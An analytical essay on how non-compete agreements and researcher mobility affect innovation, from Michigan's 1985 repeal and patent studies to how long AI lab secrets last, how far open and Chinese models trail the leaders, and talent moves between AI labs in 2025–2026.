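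The dates fit this theory poorly, because California's ban was almost a century old when Boston was still three times as large. Gilson can reply that early growth depended on other things, above all universities and, in Boston, military research money, and that job changes became important only when the first products matured. According to Xconomy's *Non-Competes Could Explain Rise and Fall of Boston’s Route 128*, the Toronto economists April Franco and Matthew Mitchell argued that non-competes may help a young industry by letting companies keep their staff, but then hold it back once it has matured. That would explain Boston's lead and its decline, but it fits chips less well, because Silicon Valley overtook Boston in chips while the industry was still young.

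Comparing two regions that differ in so many ways can't settle whether non-compete law explains why they diverged. Barnett and Sichelman (2020) reexamined the history and concluded that the law does not explain it. They also argued that the statistical studies available at the time had not shown that non-competes reduce either job changes or innovation.

One of those studies tested whether Californians change jobs more often. According to *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used a monthly government survey to compare 20 large metropolitan areas. The researchers found that computer industry workers moved between local employers more often in California than elsewhere. They found no such difference in other industries, even though California's ban covers those too. They suggested that computer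 engineers gain more from being free to move, because the industry builds its products from separate modules and skills transfer easily between companies, but said they could not rule out local culture as an explanation.

### Michigan's accident

Michigan provides a better test because its law changed while its culture did not. The state had banned non-competes since 1905. On 27 March 1985, an antitrust reform repealed the statute containing the ban, apparently by mistake. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes as a reason for the reform. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan lawyer, recalled, "We backed our way into it." Lawyers soon noticed the change and wrote about it in their journals. Two years later, the legislature confirmed that employers could enforce non-competes if the terms were reasonable.

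Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in ten other states that continued to restrict non-competes. A patent names the inventor and usually the employer, so they counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. In simplified form, they calculated

effect of non-competes = (Michigan after ÷ Michigan before) ÷ (other states after ÷ other states before) − 1

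where each term is the rate at which inventors changed employers. If the rate had doubled elsewhere but risen by only 60% in Michigan, for example, the effect would be 1.6 ÷ 2 − 1, or −20%.

The actual estimate was very close to that, a fall of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. Marx and Fleming later gave the fall as 8.1% for all Michigan inventors. Car companies may account for part of the difference, since the 2008 draft found that their inventors had become more mobile relative to others in the state. The published article, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, keeps the draft's other main finding, that the effect was stronger for specialists. In the draft, inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average became about 12% less likely to move, on top of the general fall. Specialists probably have the most knowledge that a direct competitor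 could use.

The number of job changes in Michigan rose, but more slowly than in the other states, so the result depends on choosing the right states for comparison. Marx and colleagues checked this by building a "synthetic Michigan", a weighted average of other states that had closely matched Michigan before 1985. Job changes in the real and synthetic Michigan diverged soon after the reform. But California made up about a quarter of the synthetic Michigan, and if its technology boom encouraged people there to change jobs, the effect of the law would look too large.

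Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, studied changes in the law across many states and found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced both job changes and earnings, especially among the workers most likely to have signed one. The evidence that these contracts affect where people work is now strong.

Non-compete agreements can also push engineers into other industries. Mueller, in *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*, followed 600,000 American inventors and found them 25% more likely to move to another industry after their state began enforcing non-competes more strictly. Those who moved ended up in jobs that suited them less well. In Michigan, technical staff who switched industry after 1985 also earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses*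 (2016), presumably because they could use less of what they knew.

Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that Michigan also lost inventors to states where employers could not enforce non-competes, and that inventors with many collaborators and influential patents were the most likely to leave. The result holds when moves to California are excluded, so the attraction of Silicon Valley does not explain it.

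Rabaut thought that the law had weakened again by the late 1990s. On a scale from 1 (no chance of enforcing a non-compete) to 10, he rated Michigan 1 before the reform, 8 just after it, and later between 4 and 6, because "judges got sick of noncompetes". Employers had also become less keen on the contracts, which kept them from hiring rivals' engineers as well as keeping rivals from hiring theirs.

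### From job changes to patents

Fewer job changes affect the pace of technology only if they also affect what people invent. The most thorough study of this is Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei's *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023). They scored every state in each year from 1991 to 2014 on how easily an employer could enforce a non-compete. The score combines seven legal questions, such as how much the employer has to prove and whether a court may rewrite a contract that is too broad.

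States' scores changed 73 times over the period, and about 90% of the changes came from court decisions. In 2002, for example, a judge in a Virginia case held that employers had to offer employees more than keeping their jobs in return for signing a non-compete. A lawsuit between one employer and a former employee can set the rule for a whole state, so it is less likely that the rules changed because a state's technology companies were already growing or shrinking.

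The main comparison covers 15 states that changed their rules and 11 that never did, from four years before each change to ten years after. In simplified form, the model is

expected patents = exp(β × enforceability + state effect + year effect)

The study gives more weight to patents that others cited more often. As in the East German study, the state and year effects remove lasting differences between states and changes that affected every state at once. When a state tightened its rules by an average amount, its patents fell by 15.7%, or by 18.4% in comparisons within the same type of technology. The loss grew over the following ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, used a different record of changes in the law and found a fall of 13%.

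Both studies suggest that important inventions are affected at least as much as minor ones. Johnson and colleagues found a larger effect on patents whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, a sign that they opened a new line of work. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023), which Reinmuth and Rockall last revised in November 2025, also reports a larger effect on the most novel patents. But Johnson and colleagues found that inventing fell about twice as much at start-ups as at other companies, whereas Reinmuth and Rockall found in their 2024 draft that established companies accounted for most of the loss.

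A company whose engineers cannot leave has less need to patent its ideas, so some of the drop in patents may reflect inventions that companies kept secret. To test this, Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, which companies almost always patent because rivals can easily copy them. Patents fell there too, although chance alone would produce such a result about 8% of the time. They also checked whether companies became more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports, and found almost no change.

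The second check is not very informative because it records only whether a company mentions trade secrets at all, and about 87% of the reports in the sample already did. A company that began hiding twice as many inventions would look the same as before. Kang and Lee (2022), which Johnson and colleagues cite, did find that companies switched between patents and secrecy when California's law became slightly looser. Some of the 16% therefore probably reflects fewer patents rather than fewer inventions.

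The estimate also looks too large when applied to bigger changes in the law. The average change was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so crossing the whole scale would take 12 or 13 such steps. A loss of 15.7% at each step would leave a state with about 12% of its patents. Michigan moved most of the way along Rabaut's similar scale in 1985, yet patenting by the inventors whom Marx and colleagues followed did not fall below that of a synthetic Michigan until about 1995.

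That comparison also has weaknesses. Alaska makes up more than half of the synthetic Michigan used for patents, and the sample leaves out everyone who started patenting after the reform, including the founders of many new companies. But the comparison would probably have shown a loss close to 80%. Either small changes in the law have large effects that are not additive, or the 16% estimate is too high.

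Johnson and colleagues also tested whether tighter rules only move inventions between states, since some inventors leave, by comparing technologies instead of states. Technologies concentrated in states that tightened their rules produced fewer patents nationally, which would not be expected if inventions had only moved. They estimate that an average tightening in every state at once would cut patents by 23%. This figure depends on the same measures as the 16% figure, so it may be too high for the same reasons, but it is evidence that non-competes slow the whole field.

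### Whether companies invest more when staff cannot leave

The main argument for non-competes is that companies will not pay for training and research if employees can take the results to a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, banned non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August. Lipsitz, one of the three researchers behind the patent study, worked at the commission, although the study gives only the researchers' own views.

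Their results support the first half of the argument. When non-compete enforcement became stricter by an average amount, publicly traded companies raised their research spending by about 10% relative to their assets but did not change their spending on buildings and equipment. Their patents nevertheless fell by about 27%. If patents are even a rough measure of invention, the companies were inventing less despite spending more on research.

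Other studies have found different effects on investment and research. Jeffers (2023) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes raised spending on buildings and equipment but had no effect on research. Garmaise (2009) studied changes of law in Florida, Texas and Louisiana and found that public companies spent less on research where they could enforce non-competes. Marx and Fleming call this result puzzling because Garmaise also found that such companies were more willing to invest in their employees' skills. Garmaise argues that managers who cannot easily leave have less reason to improve their own skills, so companies avoid work that demands highly skilled people.

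These studies use different changes in the law and measure a company's exposure to them in different ways. Johnson and colleagues average the rules of the states where a company's inventors live. This seems better than using the state of its headquarters, because the law that applies is usually that of the place where a person works. Their result on research spending is therefore probably the best of the group, but the disagreement between the studies is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

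Non-compete enforcement may change the type of research companies do as well as the amount. Conti (2014) studied changes of law in Texas and Florida and found that stricter enforcement led companies to take on riskier projects. That makes sense if a company fears losing its engineers just as a long project succeeds. Xiao (2022) found nearly the opposite in medical devices, where stricter enforcement led to more work that built on existing knowledge and less that departed from it. New combinations of ideas may be rarer when fewer people arrive from other companies.

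Johnson and colleagues still conclude, in the January 2026 revision of their study, that stricter enforcement of non-competes encourages research spending but reduces innovation overall. Non-competes do give companies a reason to invest in research, but the benefit to innovation seems to be smaller than the harm done by keeping workers from changing employers.

### What the hiring company gains

A company's progress after hiring a rival's engineer overstates the effect of any methods the engineer brought from the rival. The company also gained a skilled worker, and it was probably already spending heavily on the same technology, which is why it wanted the engineer. A company that can outbid the leader for staff can often outbid others for equipment too.

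Johnson and colleagues roughly separated these effects by dividing patents into those that cite at least one other American company and those that cite only the company's own work, universities, governments or foreign sources. Stricter enforcement reduced the first group about twice as much as the second. If the second group owed nothing to knowledge from rivals, about half of the loss in the first group came from losing that knowledge. The rest would come from other causes, such as fewer new companies and people in jobs that suit them badly.

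The true share could be higher, because people do not cite tacit knowledge. An engineer who learned at a previous job which experiments are a waste of time may save a new employer months without leaving a trace in any patent. The share could also be lower, because patents that cite other companies may come from crowded fields where hiring matters more for every reason.

A few companies have shown how much they valued a particular hire. Nortel, a telecommunications company, paid Motorola $11 million to release its chief operating officer from a non-compete so he could become Nortel's chief executive. Most of that sum was presumably for his ability to run a company. When Google hired Vic Gundotra, a Microsoft executive, it agreed to wait a year before he started work. Any short-lived secrets he knew would have been largely out of date by then, so Google must have wanted him mainly for skills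 that would last.

A non-compete of one or two years can do more to protect a secret than to keep a rival from acquiring skill. A year's delay completely protects a technique that will be out of date in nine months, but an engineer who knows how to build and run a chip factory can still bring most of that knowledge to the rival when the year is over.

The effect on a company trying to stay ahead also depends on whom the rules bind. The studies measure changes in state law, which help a company keep its engineers but also make it harder to hire from others. A leader that could bind its own staff while hiring freely would lose much less, so companies may want non-competes for themselves even if all of them would invent more without any. Larger companies seem to come closest to this position, since Marx found that inventors who changed jobs in Michigan after 1985 were considerably more likely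 to join a larger firm.

Employers in technical fields often draft non-competes to cover the whole country or even the world, but California's courts do not let them avoid the state's ban by writing another state's law into the contract. A company in Michigan could therefore use non-competes to slow a competitor across town and still lose its best engineers to one in California.

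## Reasoning models: how long a secret AI method lasted

Some AI secrets last no longer than a typical non-compete agreement. The example with the best-documented dates is the method behind reasoning models, which OpenAI kept secret for at least ten months. After OpenAI released a product based on the method, a rival matched it in a little over four months.

A reasoning model writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and the training makes chains of thought that lead to correct answers more likely.

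### From Q* to R1

In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck treats Q* as early work on o1 and so counts ten months of secrecy. OpenAI may have had the method for longer. Buck writes for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and relies partly on what friends inside the companies say.

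OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights and a paper describing the method. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML programming test, puts R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, because R1 reached several test scores that o1-preview had reached first. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February and Google in March.

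R1 was weaker than the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The full o1 scores about 143 and the original R1 about 139. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 142, so DeepSeek took roughly five months to match the full o1 as well.

Counted from November 2023, DeepSeek's lag was 14 months, though OpenAI had no reasoning model on the market for the first 10 of those months. But OpenAI's 2023 system was presumably much weaker than o1, so the true lag is somewhere between 4 and 14 months.

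Four months may also understate how long the copying took. DeepSeek could have started before September 2024, since the reports about Q* gave everyone in the field a reason to look for something similar. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method, which would mean that OpenAI misjudged how valuable its secret was.

### What rivals could see

Users of o1-preview could tell that it spent a long time on a problem and that this made it better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI also said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Rivals therefore knew the general method and that it worked well enough to justify moving researchers to it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one had. Hiroshima helped the Soviet Union in the same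 way, by showing that an atomic bomb could work.

Rivals still had to run experiments to find out which problems to train on, how to score the attempts and how to keep the training stable over long chains of thought. These experiments took fairly little computing for anyone who already had a good ordinary model. DeepSeek built R1 on its model V3, and Epoch's estimates imply that the extra training added only about a fifth to the computing that V3 had required. Epoch puts the total for R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but it calls that figure a speculative guess.

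Failed experiments are easier to hide, because customers never see them. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders did that more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A rival that doesn't know this may spend months and a lot of computing power reaching the same disappointing result.

### GPT-4, Chinchilla and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and spent some of that time on further training and testing. Rivals needed much longer to match GPT-4 than they later needed to match o1-preview. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML results, it took more than a year for a model with downloadable weights to equal GPT-4. That model was the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July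 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose weights are private, had overtaken GPT-4 after 12 months.

The basic recipe for GPT-4, a larger model trained on more text, was not much of a secret. But Epoch estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, five times as many as R1, and few companies could afford that in 2023. This familiar but expensive method held rivals back three or four times as long as a new method that was cheap to try. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that computing power explains most of the differences among the best models.

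Competing companies sometimes already know the same secret. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these results. Secrecy would therefore have given none of the three companies an advantage over the other two, and publication helped only people outside them.

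Epoch reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Their work took longer than R1 but needed fewer resources.

These cases probably make AI secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. We know about them because somebody copied the work or because the holders eventually published it. A technique that one company has used secretly for three years would not be among them.

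### The retreat from publishing

The leading companies publish less about their methods than they did when Bostrom wrote about openness in 2017. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full chains of thought, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Buck adds that outsiders know very little about how the companies train a model's character, and that even developers who release their weights don't disclose their mix of training data.

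Companies have also become less consistent about giving away weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. The Chinese company Alibaba has shown signs of becoming less open too. Others became more open after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

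New capabilities, by contrast, have tended to become public sooner. OpenAI took seven months to reveal what GPT-4 could do and ten months for o1. In 2026 Anthropic published test results for a model called Mythos one month after its staff began using it, although it was not offering the model to the public at the time. Buck attributes the faster releases to competition and expects them to slow down if one company gets far ahead, because that company could then keep its best models for its own research. Rivals would no longer see evidence that a new capability was possible, which seems to have helped them at least as much as any leaked detail about o1.

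The ten months of secrecy may have slowed the whole field a little. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. If OpenAI had published its method in November 2023 and the faster pace had begun immediately, the best models would have been almost 7 points further ahead after ten months, about half a year's progress at the new pace. The real loss was probably much smaller, because the method still needed work in 2023 and OpenAI was doing that work anyway.

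### How far open and Chinese models trail

Another measure of how long an advantage lasts is how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Today, this is nearly the same as asking how far Chinese models trail American ones, because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Epoch AI measures both lags with its index and lists its more specialised results in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests.

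| Models compared with the leaders | Period or date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
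| GLM-5.2, hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Epoch estimates that open models lag the leading models by four months, up from three in its previous study. This is the lowest figure in the table, partly because Epoch uses a generous rule. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent leading model that is not significantly better, so an open model can count as having caught up while its score is still somewhat lower. If Epoch requires the open model's score to be higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress for the leading models at 14 points a year. Six or seven months is probably a better estimate than four.

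The choice of test matters even more. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, but they cannot easily do so for private ones. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, while CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. On a well-known public programming test, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private programming test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

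However, private tests can exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and these servers sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to part of one of the private mathematics tests.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and two measures of its ability gave very different results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that a general ranking by the evaluator Arena placed K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until the month before. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models.

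The lag may now be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated it at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. It attributes this to the American government making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. This is a press projection, so the measured lags deserve more weight.

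We can't infer from any of these figures how long a secret lasts, because open and Chinese developers also have far fewer chips. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this alone should put China 13 months behind, but Epoch's average is seven. IFP also estimates that distillation makes up about six and a half of the 13 months, which would explain the whole difference.

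If IFP is roughly right, Chinese developers gain more from American work than they lose through American secrecy. But IFP has little evidence for its estimate of the gain from distillation. The measured lag also leaves out how long American companies hold finished models before releasing them, which ChinaTalk guesses adds two months to the American lead.

### Converting a secret into months

The value of a technique depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose a leader has a technique that makes its training k times as efficient, and a rival is equal in every other way. The rival can match the leader's present models once its own effective compute has grown k-fold. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to k gives

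t = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

The right value of g depends on what the rival can increase. A rival that cannot get more chips has to make up the difference with better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives a g of roughly 3. The more recent comparison by Mertens and colleagues implies a g of about 2.3 for techniques that the whole field shares.

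A rival that can also buy more chips catches up faster, but it is hard to say how much faster. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, a very large model that xAI released in July 2025, imply that the computing used for the largest models grew about fourfold a year. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, implies growth of only 1.6-fold a year since GPT-4. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Multiplying these growth rates by the threefold gain from algorithms gives g of about 12 and 5. A common round figure of fivefold growth in computing gives 15.

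| What grows | g | Months if k = 2 | Months if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithms only, 2022–25 | 2.3 | 10 | 33 |
| Algorithms only, 2012–23 | 3 | 7.6 | 25 |
| Algorithms and computing, judged by GPT-5 | 5 | 5.2 | 17 |
| Algorithms and computing, judged by Grok 4 | 12 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Algorithms and fivefold computing | 15 | 3.1 | 10 |

As a rough check, IFP's figures (a 16-fold advantage worth 13 months) imply g of about 13, close to the bottom of the table. A secret that doubles efficiency is therefore probably worth three to five months for a well-funded American competitor. It could be worth eight months or more for a Chinese developer with a fixed supply of chips, so export controls on chips also make American secrets more valuable.

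The formula gives the size of the lag while a method stays secret, but not how long the secret will last. If the reasoning method multiplied efficiency by ten, for example, a rival without it would have been about ten months behind at g = 15, but only until it found the method too, which took DeepSeek a few months. A technique that only doubles efficiency but stays secret for three years would keep the same rival three months behind throughout. The lags from independent techniques add together. At that growth rate, three techniques that each double efficiency would put a rival about nine months behind, and a company could lose one of them to a departing engineer and keep the other two secret.

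### Insights that pay off at large scale

The formula treats k as a fixed number, but some techniques help more as the amount of computing grows. Epoch's example is the transformer, which saves a larger share of the computing in a large training run than in a small one.

A stolen technique of this kind helps a rival less if it has few chips. Suppose the technique doubles efficiency at the leader's scale but improves it by only 30% at the rival's. At g = 15, the rival gains a little over one month instead of three. A competitor with as many chips as the leader would gain the full three months, so a leak to another large American company could harm the leader more than a leak to a smaller Chinese one.

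Small developers also find it harder to tell which techniques will work at large scale, because testing them takes a lot of computing. Epoch notes that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models, although they can learn from everything the American companies publish or release. They would presumably spend less on experiments if copying gave them most of what they needed.

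Having few chips does push developers to look for techniques that save computing. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a more efficient form of the transformer's attention mechanism and a simpler method of reinforcement learning. But it published both, so American companies could use them too, on far more chips.

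## Researchers who move between AI labs

A published method reaches every competitor at once, but unwritten know-how usually spreads when people change jobs. Many prominent AI researchers changed jobs in 2025 and 2026. Meta recruited especially heavily from its rivals, and a year after a failed release it had a model near the top of the rankings. But Meta also spent so much on computing in that period that it is hard to tell how much hiring contributed to its recovery. Meanwhile, the leading labs hired many more researchers than they lost.

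### How many people move

The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many of the people four AI labs hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, which means the labs lost roughly 11 to 20% a year. Silicon Valley's electronics firms lost more than 35% a year in the 1970s, so AI labs were keeping their staff fairly well, at least before the bidding war of summer 2025.

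An engineer was eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. SignalFire expected some of this imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Most of the people who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months went to these three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

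Some of the researchers who moved were very senior. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day of that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, chose to join Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other well-known researchers to found a start-up.

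Meta did most of its recruiting from rivals in June and July 2025. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, a tally of press reports from January 2025 to August 2026, counts 13 researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI, 13 who moved there from DeepMind, and 18 who left Meta for other labs. It counts 68 moves between labs in all, while Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* counts only 41 over almost the same period. These counts are therefore rough, but both show Meta as the main destination.

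Many recruits bring no secrets from a rival lab. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found that Anthropic and OpenAI hired most often from Google and Meta, but also from companies such as Stripe, which processes payments.

### Meta as a test

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment and was widely criticised. Meta later admitted that it had used special, unreleased versions of the model to get better test scores. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the start-up Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

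The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after Wang arrived. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher on an index that the evaluator Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the new model 52 points, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 models it tested. But Muse Spark reasons before it answers, which Llama 4 did not do. Part of the improvement therefore came from a method that Meta could have learned without hiring anyone, because DeepSeek had published it in January 2025.

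Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The scores below come from its *Muse Glimmer* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), which appear to use the same version because Muse Spark 1.2 has the same score in both.

| Model | Developer | Score, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 53 |
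| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66 |

By September, Meta had nearly caught up. But Zhipu AI was only one point behind Meta, though it had far less computing power and could not match Meta's pay offers. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese models often do worse on private tests than on public ones, and some of their ability may come from distillation. Still, Zhipu's score suggests that a developer can get this close to the leaders without hiring a team away from them.

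Computing power is the main alternative explanation for Meta's recovery. In July 2026, Meta said its AI-related spending could reach $145 billion that year, according to NDTV's *Meta Unveils AI Models 'Wonder', 'Wonder Full' To Rival OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In October, Meta released a much larger model, Muse Wonder. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Zuckerberg said reaching that point had taken "a large amount of compute and investment" as well as rigorous scientific work. He had little reason to say which mattered more, since he had paid for both.

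One of Meta's claims does point to better methods. The company says its team rebuilt the whole training process in nine months and can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. At the rates in the previous section, better algorithms alone take 25 to 33 months to produce a tenfold gain. The new model came only 12 months after Maverick, so Meta caught up by about 13 to 21 months.

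The recruits' inside knowledge was probably worth much less than the tenfold figure, which is Meta's own and compares Muse Spark with an unusually poor model. The figure may also include much of the benefit of reasoning, which Epoch AI thinks improved efficiency far more than most other innovations. Meta's existing staff and the published literature must also have contributed something.

Meta's later progress also suggests that it gained more from the recruits' skill than from their secrets. Its score rose by eight points between July and September 2026, more than a year after most of the recruits had joined. By then, much of what they remembered about OpenAI's methods would have been out of date or widely known. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* also reports that several of the prized recruits had left quickly, some of them for OpenAI.

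### What inside information is worth

Buck and Anders estimate the value of inside information in the Redwood Research post that also describes OpenAI's ten months of secrecy about reasoning models. Buck compares a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months later. He estimates that the two would be equally useful in making AI go well if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

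To reach his estimate of 2.5 months, he considered what insiders know about safety work, the abilities of new models and algorithms. He thinks their biggest advantage is in safety, such as knowing how companies train a model's character and deal with misbehaviour. Their early knowledge of new models matters less, because companies now release models soon after finishing them. He puts algorithms last, partly because he doubts that the details matter much for safety. The estimate is a median guess, similar to the median view of the company staff he asked, and he says he is not very sure of it.

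A competitor would rank these kinds of information almost in reverse. It would value the algorithms most, including the failed experiments, and have little use for knowing how trustworthy another company's managers are. Buck compares an employee with himself, a well-connected outsider who hears a lot of rumours, but a rival lab has run thousands of its own experiments and may already know much of what a new recruit could tell it. The estimate also covers only information, not the skill to use it. A recruit could therefore save a competitor much more or much less than 2.5 months.

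Buck also describes two things that make any one departure matter less. Compartmentalisation keeps technical staff from learning everything about their own company, although he thinks they know more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't. Gossip also spreads without anyone changing jobs, and he often hears about one AI company from friends at another.

### Contracts, courts and passports

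Most of the leading American labs are in California, which does not enforce non-competes, so they rely on confidentiality agreements. DeepMind is based in London, where non-competes can be enforced. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind stops some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, while paying their normal salary and giving them no work. For this reason, Jumper will probably not start at Anthropic until 2027, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. Many secrets can go out of date during such a delay, but Jumper will still have his scientific judgement.

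In California, a lab that suspects a leak has to go to court. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by the company, only that eight employees had left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI tried again with new allegations, but Lin dismissed those in June and did not allow another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

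Lin reasoned that asking recruits about their previous projects is a routine part of hiring. If it counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". The ruling didn't decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of the separate suit against him. But the ruling suggests that a lab needs evidence of something more specific, such as a request for copied files, before it can hold a competitor responsible. Apple has sued OpenAI on a more specific claim, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

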